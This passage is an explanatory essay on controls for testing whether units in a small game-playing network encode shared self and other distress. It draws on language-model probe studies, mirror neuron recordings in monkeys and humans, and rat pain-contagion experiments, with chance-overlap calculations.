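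Klein found this problem in readings taken from language models. Many different probes could detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, with nearly the same accuracy. Klein then changed only the opinion of the food in the reviews. In one model, this moved the "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. As a control, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which hardly moved the scores. The problem came mostly from training data in which good food and good service went together. When Klein trained probes on data without that link, the scores of the most accurate ones moved by only 2% to 28%.

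The most direct control for input magnitude is to train new networks in which distress has a small number, such as 1. Feeding a 1 to the already trained network would prove little, because it learned that distress is a 9, and even a true distress detector would not respond to the 1. If distress is 1 and hopping is still 4 or 5, the players' total falls from 9 in calm states to 6 when Frog is in distress, 5 when Toad is, and 2 when both are. The adding unit from the start of this section stays at zero in every state. However, a new network might learn a unit with negative weights that responds to low totals.

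One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each square six on-off inputs, one each for Frog hopping, Toad hopping, jumping, leaping, helping and distress. Whichever applies is set to 1 and the others to 0. This takes 192 inputs instead of 32, but any state with two players now contains exactly two 1s, whatever the players are doing.

Even so, the network could rebuild the old number line. Zhu, Qiu and Fu (2024), in *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders*, proved that the first layer of a network with one-hot inputs can compute anything it could compute from any other code. Setting the six weights on each square to 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 would recreate the adding unit. Recoding therefore removes the arithmetic that forces a unit to respond more to a 9 than to an 8, but the network can still learn that ranking if it helps to choose moves.

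The original code uses the same 9 for both players' distress, so some of the overlap between self and other is in the input before any training. If Frog and Toad had separate distress inputs, a unit would respond strongly to both only if training had given it a positive weight on each.

A recoding test also needs a comparison with randomly chosen units. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked in language models for units that respond most to a particular number, and checked whether they still did when "17" became "seventeen". In three families of models, the correlation between a unit's responses to digits and to words was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen units. Wu and colleagues also found that units they had picked for responding to a single concept were far less selective on new examples. Tests of candidate mirror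 neurons should likewise use new states, and include random units from the same network and units from untrained networks for comparison.

A rare event that harms nobody can test for novelty. For example, players might sometimes sneeze, which never changes the correct move. Sneezing and distress need different numbers so that the network can tell them apart. To balance input size, half the networks should use 9 for distress and 10 for sneezing, and the other half the reverse. Sneezes should be as common as distress, and they must appear in training, because otherwise they would be unfamiliar as well as large. If a unit responds to sneezes, making them common in some networks and rare in others would help show whether it responds to their size or their rarity.

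*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) used a harmless control of this kind to overturn a near-perfect result. Probes on a language model's activations had distinguished two ways of describing causation, as in "Larry stopped the car" and "Larry caused the car to stop", with 97% to 100% accuracy. The researchers then added sentences such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have the longer structure but don't describe causation. The probes should have performed at chance on these, but they scored 87.5% to 97.5% because they had mostly learned to recognise complicated sentences.

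Retraining gives evidence about networks of this kind, but not about L1N3 in particular. Training tends to remove responses that don't help with choosing a move, so a new network might not respond to sneezes even though L1N3 would have. A quick check on L1N3 itself is to compare existing states in which Frog helps while Toad hops (8 + 5) with those in which Frog hops while Toad is in distress (4 + 9), keeping the positions and the ground the same. A unit that adds its inputs with equal weights has the same activation in both.

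### Good events and matched moves

Neuroscientists have long controlled for arousal by including an outcome that is both intense and good. The review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) explains the logic of comparing responses to good, neutral and bad outcomes. If a cell tracks value, its response to the neutral outcome falls between its responses to the good and bad ones. If it tracks intensity, good and bad outcomes both shift its activity in the same direction from neutral. Without the good outcome, a cell that responds to bad things because they are bad can't be distinguished from one that responds because they are arousing.

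In an experiment described in the review, Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson offered monkeys one or three drops of juice for success and threatened them with a one-second or eight-second time-out for failure. The monkeys worked harder when either the reward or the penalty was large. Cells in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, fired more in both cases. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps evaluate outcomes, cells fired most for the large reward and least for the large penalty.

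This is harder to copy in Frog and Toad than it looks, because the networks only learned which move went with which state. A feast is not good or exciting to them unless it affects the correct move. A real test of arousal would need networks that learn from rewards, and a common event with a small input value and a large reward, such as a swarm of flies that fills a player's energy at once.

Any such event may also change what the player should do next. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, dealt with this by measuring firing before a light showed rats whether to go left or right. The light came on at least 750 milliseconds after the start of an odour that meant a large reward, a small reward, or a small reward with a threat of bitter quinine for mistakes.

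They recorded 333 cells in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and motivation. Of the 111 that fired more during the odours, 57 also fired more when the reward arrived, and their average response followed value. Another 34 fired less when the reward arrived, and their average response was stronger to both the large reward and the threat than to the small reward. But individual cells varied a lot. Only 21% of those 34, about seven, fired significantly more for the threat than for the small reward, and 9% fired significantly less.

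A network without memory can't wait for a second signal, but the experimenter can choose states in which the correct move is the same with and without distress. Frog should sometimes jump for a fly when calm, so those states can be the baseline for a distressed Frog who should also jump. For Toad, the designer could add states in which Toad is stuck with a fly overhead but will soon get free, so Frog should keep hopping. If a candidate responds only when the correct move changes, it tracks the move.

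All four candidates respond more to Frog's distress than to Toad's. This could be because Frog is the "self", or because Frog's number rises by 5 and Toad's by only 4. Another way to check the adding account is to swap the hopping numbers, so that Frog's is 5 and Toad's is 4, and train new networks. Adding units should then respond more to Toad's distress. A separate set of networks could learn Toad's best moves instead of Frog's, using the original numbers. If the stronger response then moves to Toad, it depends on who the self is.

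### What each reading predicts

The table shows how a unit that responds to both players' distress should behave if it tracks only the property in the first column. The good event is common and has a small number, and neither added event changes the correct move.

| What the unit tracks | Distress as on-off inputs | Rare harmless event, large number | Intense good event | Correct move held constant | Hopping numbers swapped |
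|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input magnitude | Stops responding to distress | Responds | No response | Still responds to distress | Stronger response moves to Toad |
| Novelty | Still responds | Responds | No response | Still responds | No change |
| Arousal | Still responds | No response | Responds | Still responds | No change |
| Upcoming move | Still responds | No response | No response | Stops responding | No change |
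| Negative valence | Still responds | No response | No response | Still responds | No change |
| Distress, shared by self and other | Still responds | No response | No response | Still responds | No change |

Each of the first four readings differs from shared distress in at least one column, so none of them alone can explain a unit that passes all five tests. The unit could still be a mixture, so the size of each response matters as well as its presence. The last two rows are identical, and separating them requires adding a different misfortune to the game, such as a thief who takes a player's points but not their energy. A unit for negative valence should respond to the theft, while a unit for this kind of distress should not.

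That gap was easy to find because negative valence was already on the list. Controls exclude only the alternatives that somebody thought to test, so Klein treats passing them as necessary evidence that a score measures what its name claims, but not as proof. The 2014 review by Bissonette and colleagues has an example from brain imaging. Researchers gave people strong and weak odours, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and found that the amygdala, a region often associated with fear, responded to strength and not to pleasantness. A similar experiment with tastes had the same result, which suggested that the amygdala codes intensity. Another team then included neutral odours and found that strong ones raised its activity no more than weak ones did, so intensity mattered only when the smell was also pleasant or unpleasant.

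Frog and Toad has at least one such alternative that is missing from the table. When either player gets stuck, both soon have to stop. A unit that tracks whether the way forward is blocked would therefore respond to both Frog's distress and Toad's, and would pass all five tests without representing distress at all. To detect such a unit, the designer would have to add a harmless obstacle, such as a gate that closes briefly while neither player is in distress.

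## Cells that respond to doing and seeing an action

Neuroscientists found mirror neurons in monkeys more than thirty years before the Frog and Toad study, and from the start they used several controls that the study lacks. They still disagree about what the cells represent. Much of the disagreement is about counting and experimental design, so it applies to artificial units too.

### The macaque recordings

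Researchers first found mirror neurons in area F5, a part of the monkey's premotor cortex that helps control the hand and mouth. F5 cells fire when the monkey grasps, holds or tears something. *Understanding motor events* (di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues, 1992) reported that many of them also fire when the monkey watches an experimenter do something similar, such as placing food on a table or taking it from a colleague's hand.

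In *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) recorded from 532 cells in area F5 of two monkeys. The monkeys reached for raisins, pieces of apple and laboratory objects of different sizes. Small objects call for a precision grip between thumb and index finger, and large ones for the whole hand. The monkeys also watched an experimenter grasp, place and handle things. The researchers found 92 cells (17%) that fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched, and called them mirror neurons. Another 25 fired only when the monkey watched.

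Gallese and colleagues then compared the actions each cell fired for when the monkey acted and when it watched. They called 29 of the 92 cells strictly congruent, because both the action and the way of doing it matched. One of these fired when either the monkey or the experimenter dug food out of a hole with an index finger, but not when the monkey picked up food with a precision grip. Another 56 were broadly congruent, meaning the actions were related but not identical. Most of these (46) fired for one of the monkey's own actions and for two or more of the experimenter's. The other seven showed no clear relation between the actions done and seen.

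Broad congruence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because grasping was the main action both performed and observed. Of the 92 cells, 71 fired when the monkey grasped with its hand, and 69 fired when it watched a hand grasp something. If we paired the cells' performed and observed actions at random, about 53 cells (71 × 69 / 92) would still respond to grasping in both cases. Strict congruence is less likely to arise by chance, because the type of grip must also match.

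### Food, arousal and hidden movement

A cell might fire when someone picks up a raisin because of the raisin, the expectation of food, or the excitement of something happening. Gallese and colleagues found that neither a raisin lying on a tray nor faces had any effect. One cell fired as the experimenter's hand closed on the raisin, stopped while the tray moved towards the monkey, and fired again when the monkey took the food. A cell that tracked the expectation of food should have fired as the tray approached. Emotional gestures, such as threats, also had no effect, which counts against arousal. The responses did not weaken with repetition, which counts against novelty.

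Miming a grasp without an object produced little or no response, as did picking up food with pliers. Later work qualified the result for mimed grasps. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* that most mirror neurons respond to movements without an object, but less strongly.

A monkey that grasps something usually sees its own hand, so a purely visual cell could fire both when the monkey grasps and when it watches a grasp. Gallese and colleagues therefore tested 14 mirror neurons while the monkey grasped in the dark, and all 14 still fired. A purely motor cell would also fire in both conditions if the monkey tensed its own hand while watching. In separate sessions, recordings from hand and mouth muscles showed no activity while the monkey watched.

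The researchers also checked that the monkeys kept still by recording 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. None fired during watching. However, Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, cite later recordings in which 65 of 132 output cells in that area responded during both doing and watching. The muscle recordings are therefore the better evidence of stillness.

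These controls make it unlikely that the typical F5 mirror neuron simply responds to anything striking. They don't show what it does represent, or whether the overlap between doing and seeing an action is larger than we should expect anyway.

### Recordings from people

Researchers can rarely record single cells in people. Mukamel, Ekstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Single-Neuron Responses in Humans during Execution and Observation of Actions*, did so in 21 epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The doctors chose the electrode sites, which did not include the likely human counterpart of F5.

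The patients watched short videos of a hand grasping a mug with a precision or whole-hand grip, and looked at pictures of smiling and frowning faces. In other trials, a word on the screen ("finger", "hand", "smile" or "frown") told them to do the action themselves. As a control, they read the same words without moving. Mukamel and colleagues counted a cell as responding to doing an action only if it did not respond to the word alone. This excluded cells that responded to the idea of a smile, whether shown as a picture or a word.

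Of 1,177 cells, 276 responded only to doing, 203 only to seeing and 167 to both. Of those 167, 90 were "matching" cells, which responded to doing and seeing the same action, and 77 responded to different actions, such as seeing a smile and making a frown. (In 512 of the 1,177 recordings, the electrode picked up several neighbouring cells that could not be told apart. One "cell" that responds to both might then be two cells that each respond to one.)

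The direction of the responses also varied. Mukamel and colleagues found 68 matching cells in the four regions that had the most. Of these, 33 fired more during both doing and seeing, 21 fired less during both, and 14 changed in opposite directions. Most of those 14 fired more when the patient acted and less when the patient watched. The researchers suggested that such cells might help people distinguish their own actions from other people's, or stop them from imitating what they see.

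### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose that 30 of 100 cells respond to doing and 30 respond to seeing. If the two responses are independent, 30% of the 30 doing cells will also respond to seeing, which gives 9 cells that respond to both. Someone looking for mirror neurons would find nine, even though nothing connects the two responses. In general,

expected number for both = (number for doing × number for seeing) / all cells.

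The published counts from two studies allow this comparison. The expected numbers come from applying the formula separately to each brain region or recording session and summing the results.

| Study | Cells | Respond to doing | Respond to seeing | Both, expected | Both, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukamel and colleagues | 1,177 | 443 | 370 | 144 | 167 |
| Zhao and Schieber | 806 | 725 | 558 | 503 | 535 |

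In both studies, the overlap is larger than expected under independence, but not by much. The excess is 23 cells in the human data, about three standard deviations, and 32 cells in the monkey data. The monkey evidence is weaker than it appears because some cells may be counted in more than one session.

Mukamel and colleagues ran their own chance tests to answer a different question. One tested whether matching cells made up more than 5% of a region, and the parahippocampal gyrus, a region involved in memory, passed easily with 19 out of 154. But 69 of its cells responded to doing and 65 to seeing, so if the two responses were independent, we would expect 29 cells to respond to both, and 30 did. More interestingly, 54% of the 167 cells matched. If each cell responded to one of the four actions when doing and one when seeing, only 25% would match by chance. Cells that respond to several actions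 are more likely to match by chance, so 25% is too low a benchmark for them.

The overlap in the original F5 recordings is harder to judge, because Gallese and colleagues did not report how many of the 532 cells responded to doing. Of the 117 cells that responded to seeing, 92 were mirror neurons, which also responded to doing, and 25 responded only to seeing. That 79% overlap exceeds chance only if fewer than 79% of all the cells responded to doing. If 60% did, we would expect about 70 mirror neurons by chance, well below the 92 observed, but if 90% did, we would expect about 105. Hickok (2009) reports in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* that earlier F5 studies found that most cells respond to doing, but "most" could mean 60% or 90%.

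The observed overlap can't be usefully compared with chance when every cell in the sample responds to doing the action. This was true of the 433 cells that Chatzimichail and colleagues studied, 285 of which also responded to seeing it. The formula gives an expected overlap of 433 × 285 / 433 = 285, which equals the observed number whatever the cells represent.

An overlap well above chance doesn't prove shared coding. Suppose 50 of the 100 cells in the first example are nearly silent and respond to nothing. The other 50 include the 30 that respond to doing and the 30 that respond to seeing, and within this group the two responses are independent. We would then expect 30 × 30 / 50 = 18 cells to respond to both, twice the original prediction of 9, just because some cells are more responsive than others. A similar difference in responsiveness may explain part of the excess overlap in the data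 from Zhao and Schieber, where 58 cells responded to neither condition and independence across all 806 cells predicts only about 25.

### Understanding, association and value

Gallese and colleagues proposed that mirror neurons help a monkey recognise what others are doing. Hickok replied that F5 is a motor area where sights, sounds and touches become linked to movements, and that supporters of the theory must show that mirror neurons do more than this. Other F5 cells fire at the sight of an object the monkey could grasp. Researchers generally think those cells help the monkey select a grip, not understand the object. Hickok sees no reason to interpret cells that fire at the sight of a grasp any differently.

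Supporters argue that mirror neurons must represent what an action means, because some respond even when the monkey cannot see the action. In one experiment, 15% fired at the sound of an action, such as a peanut shell cracking. In another, more than half of the tested cells fired when a hand reached behind a screen for an object that the monkey knew was there. Hickok answers that the monkey could have learned which sound goes with which action, and could remember the object behind the screen. Also, if a response to sound shows that a cell codes meaning, then the 85% that did not respond to sound presumably don't code it.

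None of these experiments measured whether the monkey understood anything. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* calls the reasoning circular because it treats the cells' activity as evidence for the ability the cells are supposed to explain. A better test would be to disable the cells and check whether the monkey got worse at recognising actions. Disrupting F5 does impair grasping, but as of 2009, Hickok knew of no report that it impairs the perception of actions. Giacomo Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero, two of the theory's proponents, had argued that such a test isn't feasible because the system spans both hemispheres and includes parietal areas, other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and damage to the whole system would cause broader problems that obscure the result.

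Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) write in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* that three decades of research have produced no causal neurophysiological evidence on what the different classes of cell contribute. They trained artificial networks with 355 units to reproduce the firing of 355 recorded monkey cells, one unit per cell, and then silenced chosen groups. Silencing excitatory non-mirror units in F5 and a neighbouring area did more damage to the decoding of the monkey's own actions, while silencing excitatory mirror units in a parietal area did more damage to the decoding of other people's actions. This shows which units carry the information in the model, but the model has no behaviour, so it can't show whether a monkey needs the cells to recognise an action.

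Mirror neurons may form through learning. When a monkey grasps a raisin, it usually watches its own hand, so the cells that drive the grasp and the cells that respond to seeing it are active together. If learning strengthens the connection between them, the sight of anyone's grasp will later activate the motor cells. Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Cecilia Heyes tested this kind of learning in people in 2007. Watching someone move a finger normally makes the same finger's muscles easier to activate in the observer. The researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, the sight of an index finger moving had more effect on the little finger's muscle. The pairing therefore depends on experience and can link actions that don't match.

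In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Heyes and Catmur concluded that mirror neurons acquire their matching properties through associative learning, and that brain areas containing them help with low-level tasks such as telling grips apart, but not directly with working out what someone intends. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that cells could arise through association and still contribute to understanding. This seems logically right, since a response can be useful however it arose, but supporters still have to show that the cells do contribute.

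In 2012, Vittorio Caggiano and colleagues reported that many F5 mirror neurons respond differently to the same observed grasp depending on the object's value to the watching monkey, with stronger responses when the object brings a reward. Gallese and colleagues had found no difference between food and plain geometric solids except that the responses to solids were less consistent, probably because the monkeys lost interest in them. Caggiano and colleagues interpreted their result as showing that the cells have access to information the observer needs to choose a response. But a valuable object also attracts attention, so generic salience could contribute to the effect. Separating value from intensity would require an unpleasant outcome as well, as in the experiments that Bissonette and colleagues reviewed. The strength of a mirror neuron's response therefore depends on more than the observed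 action, although this doesn't mean that mirror neurons are just salience detectors.

### Repetition suppression

Brain responses often weaken when the same content repeats. Researchers can use this effect, called repetition suppression, to look for shared coding without recording single cells. If the same cells represent a grasp whether a person does it or sees it, then doing a grasp should weaken the response to seeing that grasp more than the response to seeing a different action. If separate cells represent doing and seeing, the response to seeing the grasp should stay at full strength.

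Three brain-imaging studies reached three different results.

- Dinstein, Hasson and colleagues (2007), in *Brain areas selective for both observed and executed movements*, had people play rock-paper-scissors against a filmed opponent. Some areas responded less both when a player repeated a gesture and when the opponent did. The researchers found no suppression from doing to seeing or from seeing to doing.
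- Lingnau, Gesierich and Caramazza (2009), in *Asymmetric fMRI adaptation reveals no evidence for mirror neurons in humans*, used meaningless hand movements. They found suppression when people saw a movement and then did it, but not when they did it and then saw it. They took the first effect to be priming, in which seeing a movement makes it easier to perform.
- Kilner, Neal and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of mirror neurons in human inferior frontal gyrus*, found suppression in both directions in a region that includes the likely human counterpart of F5.

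The choice of actions may explain some of the conflict. Kilner and colleagues used actions on objects, to which monkey mirror neurons respond best, while the other two teams used gestures without objects. A more serious problem is that mirror neurons may not show the effect at all. In 2013, Caggiano and colleagues repeatedly showed monkeys the same film of an action and found that most F5 mirror neurons did not fire less. The local field potential, an electrical signal that reflects the combined activity of many cells and their inputs, did weaken. Brain imaging follows that signal more closely than it follows cell firing. Suppression in a scanner could therefore occur without any change in mirror neuron firing, and its absence would not show that mirror neurons are missing.

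### Same cells, different patterns

Recent studies examine whether groups of cells have the same pattern of activity for doing and seeing an action. Two hypothetical cells, P and Q, show why this matters. Both fire once per second at rest.

| Condition | Cell P | Cell Q |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a precision grip | 10 | 2 |
| Doing a whole-hand grip | 2 | 10 |
| Seeing a precision grip | 2 | 10 |
| Seeing a whole-hand grip | 10 | 2 |

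Averaged over the two grips, each cell fires 6 times per second during both doing and seeing, 5 more than at rest, which makes them perfect mirror neurons by that measure. But a decoder trained on doing would learn that P fires more than Q for a precision grip, and would then misclassify every seen grip.

Zhao and Schieber looked for this kind of difference in three monkeys that handled four objects and watched a person do the same. They separated the activity common to all four movements, such as a general rise when the hand starts to move, from the activity that distinguishes one movement from another. They then measured the angle between the distinguishing patterns for doing and seeing, where 0° means identical patterns and 90° means completely separate ones. The angles were large throughout the task, and the patterns from one condition were of little use for identifying movements in the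 other.

Zhao and Schieber could still partly align the two sets of patterns by combining the cells with different weights for doing and for seeing. After this alignment, the four movements had similar relations to one another in both sets. A brain area that used the same weights for both sets would misread one of them.

Chatzimichail and colleagues found more overlap between doing and seeing. They recorded neurons in monkeys that performed or watched four grips, and identified the ten patterns of activity that captured most of the variation in each condition. The patterns found during doing explained about 65% of the variation during doing and 32.5% during seeing. The patterns found during seeing explained about 67% of the variation during seeing and 26.7% during doing. A decoder trained on one condition also worked on the other from the middle of the movement until the end of the hold.

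The decoder's success across conditions depended entirely on 67 of the 240 mirror neurons analysed, which ranked the four grips in a similar order in both conditions. This partly follows from the method, since such a decoder needs similar rankings to transfer. The other cells also met the usual definition of mirror neurons, but the decoder did not transfer when it used 67 of them drawn at random. Chatzimichail and colleagues also note that, in their earlier work, the preferences of single cells matched across conditions no more often than expected by chance.

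Each grip in this experiment was paired with one object, so the decoder might have recognised objects instead of grips. There is evidence against this in the observation trials, where the cells carried no information about the grip while the object was in view but the experimenter had not yet moved.

Human recordings suggest that shared coding of one's own and others' actions depends on the brain area. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) recorded from two people with tetraplegia, using electrodes in the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, an area that combines vision with movement planning. The participants either intended to lift, slide or rotate something with a given hand, or watched a video of someone doing so. In the parietal area, decoders trained on intended actions identified observed ones 77% of the time in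 one participant and 80% in the other (chance was 33%). Decoders trained on observed actions and tested on intended ones scored 77% and 92%. Transfer was much less consistent in the motor cortex, where one of the three recording sites showed none and the other two showed it only for some features or in one direction.

The same parietal cells did not represent observed actions automatically. In a later experiment, one participant carried out an instruction while a video showed another action. Bougou and colleagues could decode the video's action from the parietal area when the participant had to answer a question about the video afterwards, but not when the video didn't matter. The videos were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference must come from the task. This is evidence against both a fixed mirror response and a simple response to visual input. It is compatible with a code for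 actions that attention switches on.

### Counting shared units in a network

The same chance calculation applies to a co-activation index. In the first layer of the detailed Frog and Toad network, five of the 17 units have positive mirror scores. If each unit's average activation were equally likely to rise or fall for each player's distress, independently, we would expect 17 × ½ × ½ = 4.25 units to rise for both. Five is therefore close to chance, although the increases could still be unusually large. To test their size, one could keep each unit's Frog increase, randomly reassign the Toad increases among the 17 units, recompute the layer's total score, and repeat this thousands of times. If the shuffled totals often reach the real one, the index gives no evidence of a special link between self and other.

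An index like the CMNI also misses some units that neuroscientists would count, because it gives a negative score to any unit that becomes less active in either condition. Of the 68 matching human cells, 35 would score below zero, including the 21 that fired less during both doing and seeing.

The index's largest gap is that it can't detect units like P and Q, which respond to both players but to different things. No change to the formula can fix this, because Frog and Toad has only one kind of distress. In the monkey studies, researchers had tested several grips, so they could check whether a cell preferred the same grip when the monkey acted and when it watched. The game would similarly need at least two kinds of trouble, such as hunger and injury, each of which could happen to either player. A unit with a shared code for hunger should then respond more to hunger than to injury, whichever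 player is affected.

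## Cells that respond to one's own and another's pain

A cell that responds to pain is a closer parallel to a distress unit than a cell that responds to grasping a raisin. Most recordings of pain-responsive cells come from the anterior cingulate cortex, a fold near the midline of the brain. In people, this region is active both when they are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain.

### One cell in the human brain

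Hutchison, Davis and Lozano (1999), in *Pain-related neurons in the human cingulate cortex*, recorded from 11 patients during surgery for obsessive-compulsive disorder or severe depression. They applied painful heat, painful cold and pinpricks to the patients' hands, and found cells that responded selectively to painful stimuli. One of the cells that fired for pinpricks also fired when the patient watched the experimenter's hand being pricked.

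The evidence for a shared response came from that one cell. Some cells in the same area also fired when patients were expecting a painful stimulus, so the cell may instead have been responding to the patient's own expectation of pain. A patient who has just had several pinpricks may expect another when the pin comes out again.

### Shocks, a heat laser and a tone

Twenty years later, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for such cells in 17 rats. They would say that a cell signals another's pain only if it responded more to pain than to other striking experiences, and if the same rule could be used to read the level of pain from the cells' activity whether the pain was the rat's own or another's.

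Two or three weeks before the recordings, each of these observer rats received foot shocks together with a tone. This step was necessary because rats that have never been shocked show little distress when another rat is shocked. It also taught the observers to fear the tone.

In the main condition, an observer rat watched a second rat, the demonstrator, receive strong or weak foot shocks. In control trials, the shock went to a grid beside the demonstrator, so the equipment made its usual sound but neither rat was hurt.

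To study the observer's own pain, Carrillo and colleagues heated its paws or tail with a laser, because shocks would have interfered with the recordings. The strong setting made the rats pull back and lick the paw, but a setting 20% weaker did not. In control trials, the beam missed the rat.

The next day, the observers heard the tone with no shock. This controlled for general fear, since the tone makes a rat freeze but doesn't hurt. A cell that responds to anything alarming should fire for the tone as well as for the laser and the other rat's shocks.

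### Which cells responded to what

Carrillo and colleagues tracked 84 single cells through all three sessions, and 73 responded to at least one condition. When the demonstrator got a strong shock, 59 cells fired more than in the control trials. The table shows what else those 59 cells responded to, along with the results for 193 recording channels that responded to the other rat's shock. Each channel pools the activity of thousands of cells within about 0.2 millimetres.

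| Also responded to | Single cells | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain (laser), not the tone | 25 | 77 |
| The tone, not own pain | 11 | 27 |
| Both | 3 | 33 |
| Neither | 20 | 56 |
| Total | 59 | 193 |

A cell may respond slightly to the tone but fall just short of the threshold for being counted as responsive, so the researchers also compared responses to the laser and the tone directly. Of the 28 cells that responded to the laser, 23 fired significantly more for the laser than for the tone.

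If many of these cells tracked salience, those that responded to the laser would tend to respond to the tone too. Of the 59 cells, 28 responded to the laser and 14 to the tone. If those responses were independent, we would expect 28 × 14 / 59 ≈ 7 cells to respond to both, and 3 did. Of the 193 channels, 110 responded to the laser and 60 to the tone, so we would expect 110 × 60 / 193 ≈ 34 to respond to both, and 33 did. Neither overlap is larger than expected, as it would be if the responses shared a salience signal.

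The 11 cells that responded only to the tone are a further problem for an explanation based on arousal alone. Suppose the laser is more arousing than the tone. Then any cell that tracks arousal and responds to the tone should also respond to the laser, and these 11 did not. If the tone is more arousing, the 25 cells that responded only to the laser don't fit. (With 59 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three false responses to the tone.)

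The tone came a day after the other tests, and an electrode can lose a cell overnight, so some cells that seemed not to respond to the tone may no longer have been recorded. But channels are much more stable from day to day, and they included the same two selective groups.

### Do the two kinds of pain go together?

The counts are less clear evidence of a link between self and other. Carrillo and colleagues compared their 25 pain-selective cells with the roughly three expected from false positives. But the fairer comparison, as with motor mirror neurons, is with the overlap expected by chance, which is large here because 59 of the 84 cells responded to the other rat's pain.

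Besides the 28 cells that responded to both kinds of pain, 14 other responsive cells might have responded to the laser. If none did, we would expect 59 × 28 / 84 ≈ 20 cells to respond to both by chance. If all 14 did, we would expect 59 × 42 / 84 ≈ 30. The observed 28 is within that range.

*Emotional Mirror Neurons Respond to Pain in Self and Others* (Sutherland, 2019) quotes Christian Keysers, a member of the team, as saying that 60% of the neurons that responded to a rat's own pain also responded to the other rat's, "a strikingly high number". The published counts put the share at 67% (28 of 42) or more, slightly above his figure. But 70% of all the cells responded to the other rat's pain. If the true share is close to Keysers's figure, cells that respond to a rat's own pain are no more likely than other cells to respond to another's.

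### Reading one kind of pain from the other

Even if many cells respond to both one's own pain and another's, they may not encode the two in the same way. To test this, Carrillo and colleagues trained a decoder to estimate stimulus intensity from the spike counts of 69 cells. The decoder was a weighted sum of these counts, fitted to use as few cells as possible.

A decoder was first trained on trials in which the rat watched another get shocks. When it was applied without further training to trials in which the rat itself was hit with a laser, its estimates of the laser's intensity had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual intensity. When a decoder trained on the rat's own pain was used to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks, the correlation was only 0.13, which is not significantly different from zero.

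The decoder trained on the other rat's shocks relied on seven cells that also carried information about the laser. The one trained on the laser relied on four other cells, which carried no information about the other rat's shocks, so some of the cells that most clearly signal a rat's own pain do not signal another rat's pain.

The researchers then used only the 11 cells that had responded significantly to both kinds of pain, and the decoder transferred in both directions, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.60. This is weaker evidence than the first result, which showed transfer from watching to feeling with all 69 cells, without selecting them this way. The 11 cells were chosen because they fired more to the strong stimulus than to the control in both conditions, so any sum of them with positive weights will tend to rise with both kinds of pain.

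Still, the transferred decoder estimated intensity. It gave similar estimates for the weak laser and the laser that missed, and a higher one for the painful laser. We would expect this pattern from a code for pain, but also from a code for arousal, since a painful burn is presumably more arousing than a little warmth.

A stricter test would use two kinds of pain at the same intensity. Hutchison and colleagues found cells that responded more strongly to pinpricks than to other painful stimuli. If such a cell also responded more strongly to the sight of a pinprick than to the sight of an equally painful burn, arousal would be a poor explanation.

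### Silencing the region

Carrillo and colleagues also tested whether the anterior cingulate affects behaviour. They injected six new rats in that region with muscimol, a drug that temporarily inhibits neurons, and eight others with salt water. All 14 watched another rat get strong shocks and, in a separate session, heard the tone.

The rats given salt water froze about equally in both sessions. The rats given muscimol froze much less while watching, but as much as the others when they heard the tone. The drug therefore reduced their reaction to another rat's distress in particular, while leaving them able to freeze and feel afraid.

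After muscimol, the rats still froze more while watching than they had before the shocks began, so Sutherland goes too far in reporting that the drug made them "insensitive to social contagion of pain". Other experiments do support the basic effect. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, cite one other study in rats and four in mice in which inhibiting this region reduced emotional contagion, the spread of distress from one animal to another.

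This is more causal evidence than we have for the Frog and Toad network, but the muscimol would have silenced cells of every type within its spread, which the researchers estimated at about a millimetre from each injection. Those would include cells like the 20 that responded to the other rat's shocks but to neither the laser nor the tone. Silencing those cells alone could account for the change in freezing.

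The experiment also didn't test the rats' own pain under muscimol. If the same variable stands for pain in self and other, then silencing it should weaken the reaction to the laser too. If the rats pulled their paws away and licked them just as before, the region might matter only for noticing or interpreting what happens to others. (A change in the reaction wouldn't settle the matter either, because separate cells for self and other could both be within reach of the drug.)

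Keysers and Gazzola describe a more precise intervention by Andraka and colleagues, who used light to reactivate the neurons that had been active while an animal watched another get shocks. The animal showed defensive behaviour even though it was alone. If it could hide or escape, it did so instead of freezing.

This resembles the test of switching on a "trouble" variable when nobody is in trouble. The animal behaved as if something was wrong and chose a response that suited its surroundings, so the cells did more than trigger one fixed movement. But because an animal would hide from any danger, the result is good evidence that the cells can signal a threat, but does not show whether they signal another animal's pain.

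### What else the cells could be tracking

The demonstrator rats squeaked and jumped when they were shocked, and activity in the observers' cingulate was strongest in the same second. The squeaks reached about 87 decibels and were louder when the shock was stronger, so the observers' response could be partly a response to noise. The laser caused no similar squeaks, so loudness can't explain a response to both the laser and the other rat's shock. Playing the observers a harmless noise at 87 decibels would show how much loudness contributes.

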